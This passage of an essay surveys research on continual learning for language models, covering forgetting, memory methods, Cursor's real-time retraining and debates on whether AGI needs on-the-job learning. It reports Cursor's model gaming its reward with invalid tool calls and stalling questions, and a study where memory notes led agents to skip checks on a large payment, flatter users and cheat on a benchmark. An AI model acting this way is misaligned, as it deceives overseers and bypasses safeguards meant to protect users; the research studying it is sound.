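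Most of this research used small networks that learned from scratch. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen argues that the research focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Developers train language models in stages on very different material, from web pages to conversations to automatically checked mathematics. He reasons that this process would not work if each stage severely damaged what the model learned in the previous one.

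Lampinen attributes most of the improvement to size and pretraining. In a wider network, different tasks tend to change different weights, so they interfere less. Networks already trained on a broad range of data also forget less than networks that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with size. French's review mentions a 1993 version of this result, in which pretraining eliminated catastrophic forgetting on material with enough regular structure. Lampinen adds that a network often keeps the relevant information in its inner layers after its answers have gone wrong, so retraining the output layer can restore the ability. He does not claim that either problem has disappeared.

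The success of staged training is limited evidence that a model could keep learning on the job without forgetting, because developers can mix in old material, limit how far the model drifts from its previous version, and discard a training run that goes badly. An assistant that updated its weights after each day of work for one manager would learn from a narrow stream of experience, with nobody checking the result.

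#### Evidence on forgetting

In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, including Lampinen, tested the claim about interference directly. They pretrained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and occasionally inserted examples of an invented task, such as learning an arbitrary ranking of 100 tokens. Small models learned a little from each batch of examples but lost it before the next batch, while larger models kept part of it and built on it. The researchers also examined the units most involved in the task. In a model with 20 million weights, the changes due to ordinary text often conflicted with those the task required. In a model with a billion weights, the two sets of changes were almost unrelated.

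Marek and colleagues also found that larger models forget less, although replay made more difference than size. Forgetting depended on how much spare capacity a model had. They pretrained two copies of a model with 6 million weights on English and some Spanish, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish. Even with a penalty for changing its old predictions, the second copy could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run, so those models may have little spare capacity left.

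Other results show less benefit from size. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but none of the three sizes reached high accuracy on the new task without losing some of them. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer training cancelled the advantage of larger networks.

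How much a model forgets can depend much more on the new material than on the model's size. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models further on mathematics, computer code or Korean, then measured how much worse the models had become at predicting other text. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, Korean caused about nine times as much forgetting as mathematics. A model with 410 million weights forgot somewhat more than the larger one after Korean, but slightly less after mathematics.

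They traced much of this to the list of numbers a language model stores for each token, which helps determine how likely the model is to produce that token. While a model trains on Korean, most English words are never the right answer, so almost every example pushes their probability down slightly. These pushes nearly all point in the same direction, and Adam, the standard training algorithm, turns small but consistent pushes into full-sized steps. Freezing the most affected numbers during training prevented between 31% and 51% of the forgetting in five of the six settings they tested, without hurting the models' Korean.

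Editing the numbers after training recovered less than 5%, so forgotten knowledge may not always be easy to restore. Lampinen's examples, however, involve retraining the output layer, which could work better than editing it. Even an easy repair wouldn't help a manager whose assistant had forgotten the refunds unless someone noticed the problem and fixed it.

#### Evidence on plasticity

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting those that store the vocabulary, trained on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. At the end of each cycle, the researchers measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. At first, more practice with other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, but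 the larger ones held out longer. The onset followed the formula

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

where $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and $P$ is the number of weights. Since the exponent is below 1, doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8.

The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, and after 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The first figure fits an earlier study, which found that models with about a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. An assistant that read 50,000 tokens a day would add only 18 million a year, so a decline of this kind would come almost entirely from training before release. The effect was also fairly small, and the formula may not hold for models far larger than those in the experiment.

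These results still count against two of Lampinen's points. He notes that some researchers blame loss of plasticity on abrupt switches between tasks, but three of the models also lost it when all eight languages were mixed throughout. He also lists normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, and weight decay as common protections, but these models used both. Dohare and colleagues found that one type of normalisation made the problem worse, though not the type that language models use.

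Early training can also make later material harder to learn. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found that this effect nearly disappeared in sufficiently large image networks. Language models with 100 million to a billion weights still ended up worse at English when the first half of their training was on code, mathematics, German or Finnish than when both halves included English. The extra practice in English could explain part of the difference.

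Lampinen seems right that size and pretraining reduce both problems, but the reduction is gradual, and it is smaller for a model with little spare capacity. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

### Learning that builds on itself

Lampinen thinks the larger gap between people and AI is in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts will learn another one faster (positive forward transfer), and learning it may improve her understanding of the earlier ones (positive backward transfer). Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but he thinks they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as that training should allow.

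Language models often learn well from material in the context window, but there is no general recipe for carrying what they learn there into later work. Lampinen suspects that the sharp boundary between the context window and the weights may be part of the problem. In the brain, connections change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memory for particular events can work within a minute or across many years. He also thinks that combining notes, retrieval and regular updates to the weights might be enough, without redesigning models to remove that boundary.

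His claim about cumulative learning has less experimental support than his claims about forgetting. The Vietnamese tests found positive forward transfer, and more of it in larger models. But even in the largest, further practice with the other languages after the first cycle improved learning by less than about 2%. The normalised gain in *Continual Learning Bench* is closer to what he has in mind, but there are no human scores to compare it with, so it can't show how far the models are behind people.

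## Ways to let a deployed model keep learning

A developer who wants an assistant to remember a correction about refunds can store it as a line of text outside the model, as a compressed form of the numbers the model computes when it reads that text, or as a change to the weights. Text is easy to store and correct. Changes to the weights might capture more but are harder to make safely.

### Text

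The simplest method is to leave everything in the context window, but this works less well as the text grows. According to *GenericAgent* (2026), which describes an agent designed for short contexts, models are more likely to miss a fact in the middle of a long text than one near the beginning or end, and irrelevant material takes up some of their attention. Long contexts also use a lot of memory. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes to answer a single question about a text of 128,000 tokens.

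Harnesses therefore discard some material and save the rest elsewhere. *LOCA-bench (2026)* describes two common tools. Context editing removes old material from the context window according to fixed rules, and a memory tool lets the model create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that the memory features in ChatGPT and Claude summarise past conversations into a profile of the user, which the harness inserts at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents read a file of project instructions at the start of every session.

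When the notes are too long for the model to read every time, the harness has to search them, a technique developers call retrieval-augmented generation. This fails when the search misses the right note. For example, a search for "third-quarter revenue" might miss a note about refunds in "monthly sales".

A model can also ruin its own notes by rewriting them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrote its whole file of lessons after every task. After 60 steps the file had 18,282 tokens, and the system's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the system had achieved without notes.

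Their own method, ACE, avoids this by keeping each lesson as a separate entry in a playbook. The same model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector examines the attempt and its outcome and extracts lessons.
3. The curator turns the lessons into short entries, which ordinary software adds to the playbook. The software also removes duplicates and counts how often each entry has helped or done harm.

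On AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in everyday apps such as email, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4% to 56.1% when it used ACE to build up a playbook during the test. The model never saw the right answers and relied on signals such as whether its code ran.

ACE depends on such signals, because without reliable feedback the playbook can fill up with false lessons. In a test of labelling financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the model was told the right answer after each attempt, but fell to 67.3% when it wasn't.

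### Learning from feedback at work

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether ordinary feedback is enough for a model with fixed weights to improve. Their agent, running on the open-weight model Mistral Large, served simulated customers of a bank. It could always search about 700 policy documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, under three conditions:

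- With no memory, it started afresh each time.
- With "experience", it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded.
- With "instruction", it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

In the two conditions with memory, the agent then wrote down a rule, such as what to do when a customer makes a certain request, and could search its rules during later attempts.

| | No memory | Experience | Instruction |
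|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all four attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Chance of solving a task again after solving it once | | 88% | 65% |

These success rates are averages. On the first attempt, the agent solved between five and nine tasks in every condition. By the fourth, it solved 14 with experience and 23 with instruction.

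The memory helped the agent when it repeated a task, but there is little sign that it helped with new ones. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so it began most of its first attempts with lessons from many other tasks, but these made no clear difference. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because most tasks in the benchmark depend on a rule of their own. A new employee who had learned to subtract refunds in the monthly report would probably do the same in the quarterly one, but this experiment doesn't show that the agent could.

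Retention was lower with instruction, perhaps partly because the tasks were harder. Instruction led the agent to solve 22 tasks that it never solved without memory, compared with five for experience. The size of the retention gap is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2 to 47 percentage points.

The setup was also favourable because the feedback was always correct, whereas a real customer may leave satisfied with a wrong answer. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system. But the main result also held for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with instruction.

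Each model could also use the other's notes. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the rules Sonnet 5 had written, compared with 17.0% with its own. A company that stores lessons as text could therefore replace its model and keep much of what the old one had learned.

### Compressed activations

As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers for every token and consults them when it writes its answer. This store, the KV cache, is the reason that long contexts need so much memory. Eyuboglu and colleagues train a much smaller substitute, which they call a cartridge, for a particular collection of documents:

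1. The model reads part of the collection, asks itself questions about it and answers them.
2. Training adjusts the numbers in the cartridge, but not the model's weights, until the model makes nearly the same predictions with the cartridge as it did with the text in view.
3. The harness loads the cartridge whenever someone asks about the documents.

With cartridges, a model answered as well as it did with the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. Cartridges also let a model with a 128,000-token window draw on a 484,000-token textbook about Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The simpler approach of training the cartridge to predict the documents' own text produced a model that could recite them but couldn't answer varied questions about them.

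The main drawback is the amount of computation needed to make a cartridge. For a model with 8 billion weights, training one took about 30 minutes on eight high-end chips. That might be worthwhile for a policy manual that hundreds of employees consult, but not for a correction the manager made this morning. Harnesses can load two cartridges together without further training, so a company might be able to add one for each month's documents, though Eyuboglu and colleagues tested only pairs.

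### Changes to the weights

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaces one of a model's layers with a table of a million memory slots to limit forgetting. The model uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token, so training can change a few of them and leave the rest unchanged.

Some slots help with grammar or other general tasks, and changing those would do damage. To find the slots specific to the new material, the method gives each slot $i$ a score:

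$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log\frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the model uses the slot while reading the new material, $N$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $n(i)$ is the number of those batches in which the model uses the slot. Suppose a slot accounts for 1% of all use on the new material and $N$ is 1,000. If the model uses the slot in every ordinary batch, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/1,001) = 0. If the model uses it in only nine of them, the score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores.

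Researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA (a popular method that trains a small add-on to the weights), and by 11% with sparse updates.

The method has been less useful so far than this suggests, because its tests covered only factual questions, which a search could answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and hope to extend the method to skills such as programming. Their model also had its memory table from the start of training, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning (2026)* added such tables to models that had already finished pretraining and again found little forgetting.

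#### Self-distillation

A model can often do a task correctly with an example in its context window. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this ability to change the weights. As in the training that helped small models with requests that arrive in pieces, the same model acts as teacher and student:

1. The teacher receives a question and an expert's answer to it. The student receives only the question.
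2. The student writes its own answer.
3. At each word of that answer, training moves the student's predictions closer to the teacher's.

In the refunds example, the teacher would see last month's corrected report, and the student would learn to write this month's without it. The student learns from its own answers instead of copying the expert's wording, so its behaviour has to change less, which should reduce forgetting.

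The researchers used self-distillation to teach a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It got 89% of the questions fully right, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, it got 98%, again compared with 80%. A model whose retrieval always supplied the right article did slightly better, with 91% and 100%. In another experiment, a model trained with self-distillation learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill once training moved on to the next.

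The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs a model that learns well from examples, and a model with 3 billion weights did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning. Some forgetting remained even in larger models. The biggest obstacle for an office assistant may be the need for expert answers, since a manager is more likely to write "this looks off" than to supply a perfect report. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversations to future work.

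#### Models that write their own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models (2025)* introduced SEAL, a method in which a model generates a "self-edit" containing material to train on and sometimes training settings. The system applies the edit, tests the updated model and uses reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of edits that led to better results. With this training, the model's accuracy on questions about a passage it could no longer see rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and its own training material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1.

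To score an edit, SEAL needs a test with known answers, which most workplaces don't have for each new document. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation (2026)* points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the harness. In practice, both studies limited self-edits to training data and settings.

#### Learning while reading

In test-time training, a model changes some of its weights as it processes text. Titans, a design from Google researchers, has a memory module that makes a small update when the input is surprising and gradually discards older information. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a version of Titans answered over 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered across a million tokens. The largest Titans model tested had only 760 million weights.

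*Nested Learning (2025)*, from the same researchers, divides a model into parts that update at different rates. The fast parts change after every short stretch of text, while the slow ones change rarely and are meant to hold more lasting knowledge. In one experiment, models had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang from text. An ordinary model that relied on its context window lost much of its Manchu after Kalamang was added, but a version with three update rates kept nearly all of it.

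The largest model in these experiments had about 8 billion weights. On short recall tasks, ordinary models still did better than Hope, the paper's full design. Hope would also be expensive to run for many users, because nearly all of its weights can change during a session.

### Which method suits which kind of change

In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning (2026)* compared eight methods, mostly on one model with 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B. Besides ACE, cartridges, ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation, they included:

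- GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions after studying its mistakes
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question
- SDPO, which trains the model on preferences between answers that its earlier version wrote
- In-place TTT, a form of test-time training that resets the weights after each input

| What changes | Test | What worked | What failed |
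|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Using software tools, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation | GEPA learned finance quickly, then lost almost all of it |
| Particular facts | Monthly changes to Wikipedia | GRPO | Self-distillation damaged facts that had not changed |
| Gradual trends | Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation and cartridges | GRPO, GEPA and ACE did worse on future years |
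| The results of the agent's own actions | Up to ten linked steps in an email app | ACE and ordinary fine-tuning | Success fell as the chains grew longer |

Self-distillation keeps a model close to its earlier version. This helps when the model learns a new subject, but seems to hinder it when an old belief has become false. On Wikipedia facts that had stayed the same, the self-distilled model's score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GEPA, the model learned the most new facts, but its knowledge of some unchanged facts got worse. GRPO gave the best balance, although it improved scores on changed facts by an average of only 1.6 percentage points.

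GRPO's advantage disappeared when the feedback was noisy. A share price can rise after a bad report, so the training sometimes rewarded a wrong reading of the report. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, compared with roughly 50% for the untrained model. Few future years were left to test by then, so the figure is not very reliable.

The last row of the table covers only two of the eight methods, ACE and ordinary fine-tuning, which were tested on different models. ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning took an 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40% on three-step chains, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains. The smaller model was trained on a stronger agent's successful work, so it wasn't learning from its own experience.

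This study's version of self-distillation differed from Shenfeld and colleagues' method because the teacher was the model from the previous stage and didn't see an expert's answer. Its failure on changed facts is therefore only indirect evidence against their method. The study also left out plain retrieval, the obvious remedy when a Wikipedia article changes.

Still, perhaps no single method suits every lesson. The rule about refunds could be reversed next year, so an assistant should store it somewhere easy to edit. The assistant learns what the manager considers a clear chart gradually, and a change to the weights might capture that better.

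### Cursor's five-hour updates

At least one company already updates a model's weights from its users' behaviour. Cursor makes a programming tool, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it retrains its coding model, Composer:

1. Cursor releases a version of the model and records how users respond to its work.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and penalties.
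3. Training adjusts all the weights accordingly.
4. The new version goes through a set of automatic tests, and Cursor releases it if it hasn't become significantly worse.

A full cycle takes about five hours. A comparison between versions showed modest gains from real work. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor had previously used a similar process for Tab, its model that suggests code as people type. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

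The updates are frequent enough to resemble learning on the job, but every user gets the same new version. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

### Unclear learning signals

Users rarely say exactly what a model did wrong, so developers have to infer it from how users behave. If the manager quietly adds the refunds herself, the assistant may never receive a signal that it made a mistake. If she accepts the report, she might not have noticed the mistake.

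A model can also learn to exploit the signal. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty for failing. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

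Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than simulated tests do, because people who want working code will complain. That seems right for programming, where failures often show up quickly, but less so for advice whose results take months to appear. Even in programming, the signal from users is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make progress, whereas a good employee can learn from one correction.

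### Cost per user and privacy

AI companies keep costs down by processing many users' requests together on the same weights. Giving every user a separate set of weights would make this much harder. It would also take a lot of storage, since a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. A sparse update would be much smaller. Changing 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each, as Lin and colleagues did for their trivia facts, takes about one megabyte. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects the first uses to be ones where many people share an update, such as a model trained on a company's code and internal documents.

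Text is also better for privacy. A user can read a note and delete it, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this could help companies comply with laws that give people a right to have their data erased. It is much harder to remove one person's influence from weights trained on billions of tokens from many users.

But a text memory shared by several users raises its own privacy problems. The system in *Learning on the Job* can pass lessons between agents and users, so the agent is instructed to record general patterns and leave out names and account numbers. If the agent ignored this, one customer's details could turn up in another's conversation.

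### Safety tests and harmless experience

Cursor checks each new version automatically, but outside safety experts could hardly examine a model thoroughly every five hours. A new note in a memory file usually isn't tested, because the model itself hasn't changed.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can matter even when nobody has bad intentions. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to do minor programming chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note about it. In a new session, the agent had to handle a simulated high-stakes task, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The table gives some results from this and other experiments.

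| Earlier experience | Later behaviour | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User waives confirmation for minor chores | Claude Sonnet 4.6 skips a necessary check | Under 1% | 66% to 81% |
| User asks for kindness after a painful event | Claude Sonnet 4.6 prefers the weaker of two poems when told the user wrote it | 21% | 55% |
| User complains about uncritical feedback | Claude Opus 4.7 finds flaws in sound arguments | About 1% | 60% |
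| Agent corrects outdated software tests | Claude Opus 4.8 cheats on a programming benchmark | 29% | 74% |

An agent's memory can cause harm if the agent writes notes that are too broad. For example, permission to skip confirmation during one clean-up may become "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". An agent that followed this note exactly would wrongly skip confirmation on every later task that required it. Of 599 notes about such permissions, 93% were broader than what the user had said.

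The agent may also apply a memory too widely even when the wording is accurate. When the researchers gave agents the original conversation instead of a note, unsafe actions by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still rose to between 10% and 60%, so better note-taking would solve only part of the problem.

More capable models were not always safer. On the programming benchmark, notes increased cheating more in the newer Sonnet and Opus models than in the older ones. Notes barely affected cheating by Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, which rose from 18% to 19%. But after users had complained about uncritical feedback, its notes led it to claim that 54% of sound arguments were flawed.

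These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose the problem, tested mostly Claude models, and loaded each note automatically. A harness that searches its notes might not retrieve one about clean-ups when the task is a payment. But the experiments involved no attacker and no malicious text, so a filter that looks for either would not have helped.

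The harm can also build up over a long task. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) gave agents memories that conflicted with what they were doing. The damage came from errors that spread over many steps, not from a single wrong click. It was about the same whether the memory appeared in the agent's standing instructions or beside the web page it was reading.

Developers could repeat their safety tests on assistants that have accumulated months of notes. They would still have to guess which notes to include, because every user's assistant would have different ones.

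## Whether human-level AI needs learning after deployment, and how soon it could come

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates he has spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by cleaning up transcripts, finding clips worth posting and co-writing essays. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) rates their work five out of ten, but he is more bothered that it didn't improve. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things about his audience and his taste, and he found no way to help a model improve like that. He concludes that the lack of continual learning is a huge obstacle to replacing office workers.

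### Skills that are hard to write down

Patel compares instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries and fails too. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes become, because people learn the saxophone by playing it, listening and adjusting.

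Models do adjust within a session. When Patel co-writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them, and then its suggestions improve. But the model loses what it has learned about his style when the session ends, and a summary of the session preserves only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

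Zvi Mowshowitz replies point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). If four rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of them and load it at the start of every session. A comment in the code can give the reason for an improvement, and the model will see it there. The saxophone teacher could send in the same student, in the same state, as many times as he liked. These replies seem right for any preference that a few examples can show. But the user still has to notice what is worth saving, whereas a good editor does this without being asked.

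Patel's second essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, focuses more on how many small skills a job requires. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel thinks this misses why employers value people, who can learn such a task from a little feedback. Every lab prepares its slides differently and tomorrow's task will be something else, so he argues that building a training program for each one would never be worthwhile.

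Patel also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But a company that expected a breakthrough in three years could still profit from spreadsheet skills now. It is also cheaper to teach a common tool once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this last point, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

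### Sample efficiency

An employee sees few examples of most things, so she has to learn a lot from each. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares how much data people and models learn from. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is near the upper end of the range his figures imply. The ratio would be 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a million for one trained on 200 trillion.

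Patel rejects the objection that evolution did most of people's training in advance, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a trained network the size of a leading model, which takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied good learning rules. Training by evolution also wouldn't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill. An educated person can learn a new programming language without hundreds of teachers, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

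Another objection is that people also learn from what they see and touch. Counting this input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap for the same models to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. Patel points out that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent despite getting much less of this input. This partly answers the objection, but people who lack one sense still learn through the others, so neither case shows how much someone could learn from language alone.

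Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps the gap will close as they grow. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, for a model's error at predicting text:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the error that no model can avoid, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. An infinitely large model would eliminate the middle term. If the original model had the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, the infinite one could reach the same error with

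$$\left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

times less data. Patel rounds this to 10. Size alone therefore can't make up a difference of thousands, let alone a million. But the formula describes one way of training, so a better method could follow a different curve, as he thinks the brain does.

These comparisons concern changes to the weights, but a model can learn from one or two examples within its context window. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel uses an older Llama model to compare how much information the two kinds of learning store. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at about 0.075 bits per token. When it reads a token in its context window, it stores 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times as much. Patel sees a dilemma in this. A model can learn from few examples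 in context, but that takes too much memory to continue for years. Storing what it learns in the weights takes far less memory but requires far more examples.

Poor sample efficiency may not matter for common tasks. A company can train a model on a million tax returns once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, though nobody would train a human accountant that way. Patel accepts this, so his argument depends less on AI than on how much of a job is too unusual to prepare for.

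### Jobs that allow no rehearsal

AI companies have made the most progress on tasks whose results a computer can check. Patel thinks such progress also requires tasks that can be replayed. A thousand copies of a model can try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program, and training then favours whatever worked. They can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. He thinks this is one reason models have improved more slowly at operating a computer than at programming, though developers could build replicas of popular websites for models to practise on.

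Nobody can build such a replica for starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the campaign with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. Patel asks what practice environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson.

Johnson also couldn't rerun his elections, but he learned from a few campaigns and from everything else he knew about people. AI companies are betting that broadly trained models can do the same. Patel considers this an open question, and his evidence from computer use is mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from perhaps 15% to between 65% and 70% in about fifteen months. That progress is slow only compared with progress in mathematics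 and programming.

### Other accounts of what is missing

On Patel's podcast, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him about continual learning, according to Transformer. Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student who practised for 100 hours and did almost as well would probably have the better career. On this view, a model with a perfect memory would apply the lesson about refunds to the monthly report but still fail to apply it to the quarterly one.

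Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed rely on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation that it must keep updating (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). They consider training on synthetic data a big mistake. If they are right, no amount of preparation before release can replace learning afterwards. Their hypothesis is plausible as a description of the world, but it doesn't establish how often a system needs updating. For many jobs, a new model every few months might be enough.

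In a March 2026 paper, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik objected that engineers run all of a model's learning. Drawing on how children and animals learn, they want a system that learns both by watching and by acting, and that decides for itself when to do which. This goal is more ambitious than remembering a correction, and a useful office assistant might not need all of it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a model with fixed weights can build up deep new understanding in its context window. He also rejects the common excuse that AI has had limited economic effect because companies are slow to adopt new technology. In a passage Patel quotes in his December 2025 essay, Byrnes points out that skilled, experienced immigrants fit into an economy immediately and that AGI could too. Amodei thinks the delays are real. He says large companies take many months longer than start-ups to adopt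 even Claude Code, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it. That explains a delay of months, but it is a less convincing explanation of why Patel still hires editors, since he has already tried the models.

### The case that existing methods are enough

In the same February 2026 interview, Amodei said continual learning might be unnecessary. He thinks two things that already work may be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". One is broad training, which has already given models wider knowledge than any person has. The other is learning in context, which he compares to a slightly weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job. A model can take in about a million words at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read. He did not claim to be certain and thought there might be gaps.

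Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context window and start work. Amodei said that engineers seldom complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of nearly everything that matters. Few other jobs have such a record. When Patel asked about video editing, Amodei said an AI would read Patel's past interviews, the history of his edits and what viewers wrote online, then question him and his staff. The AI could learn a lot of what an editor learns in six months this way, if it asked good questions.

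Amodei considers longer context windows an engineering problem. If an assistant processes 50,000 tokens a day, six months of work comes to roughly 6 million tokens. At the 320 kilobytes per token Patel gives for the Llama model, holding that context would take at least two terabytes for one user. Newer designs need much less, but models also tend to perform worse as their context grows. Amodei suggests this is because developers train them on shorter texts than they later have to handle. Patel wonders whether that explanation counts against Amodei's case, because if practice on short texts doesn't prepare a model for long ones, practice on office tasks might not prepare it to run a business.

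Others expect better notes to meet much of the need for learning after deployment. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that memory files and long contexts will improve enough to be quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It reports that Claude ignored an irrelevant note left in its context window, but Kimi K2.5 always found a way to bring it up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method.

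Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes a middle position in a reply reprinted with Patel's first essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He thinks that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work in much the same way. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks these differences are of degree and are shrinking. He also thinks that something other than the lack of continual learning limits AI more on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents did worse than engineers who had only three hours for a task, which is too little time for learning on the job to matter much.

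### A prediction for 2026

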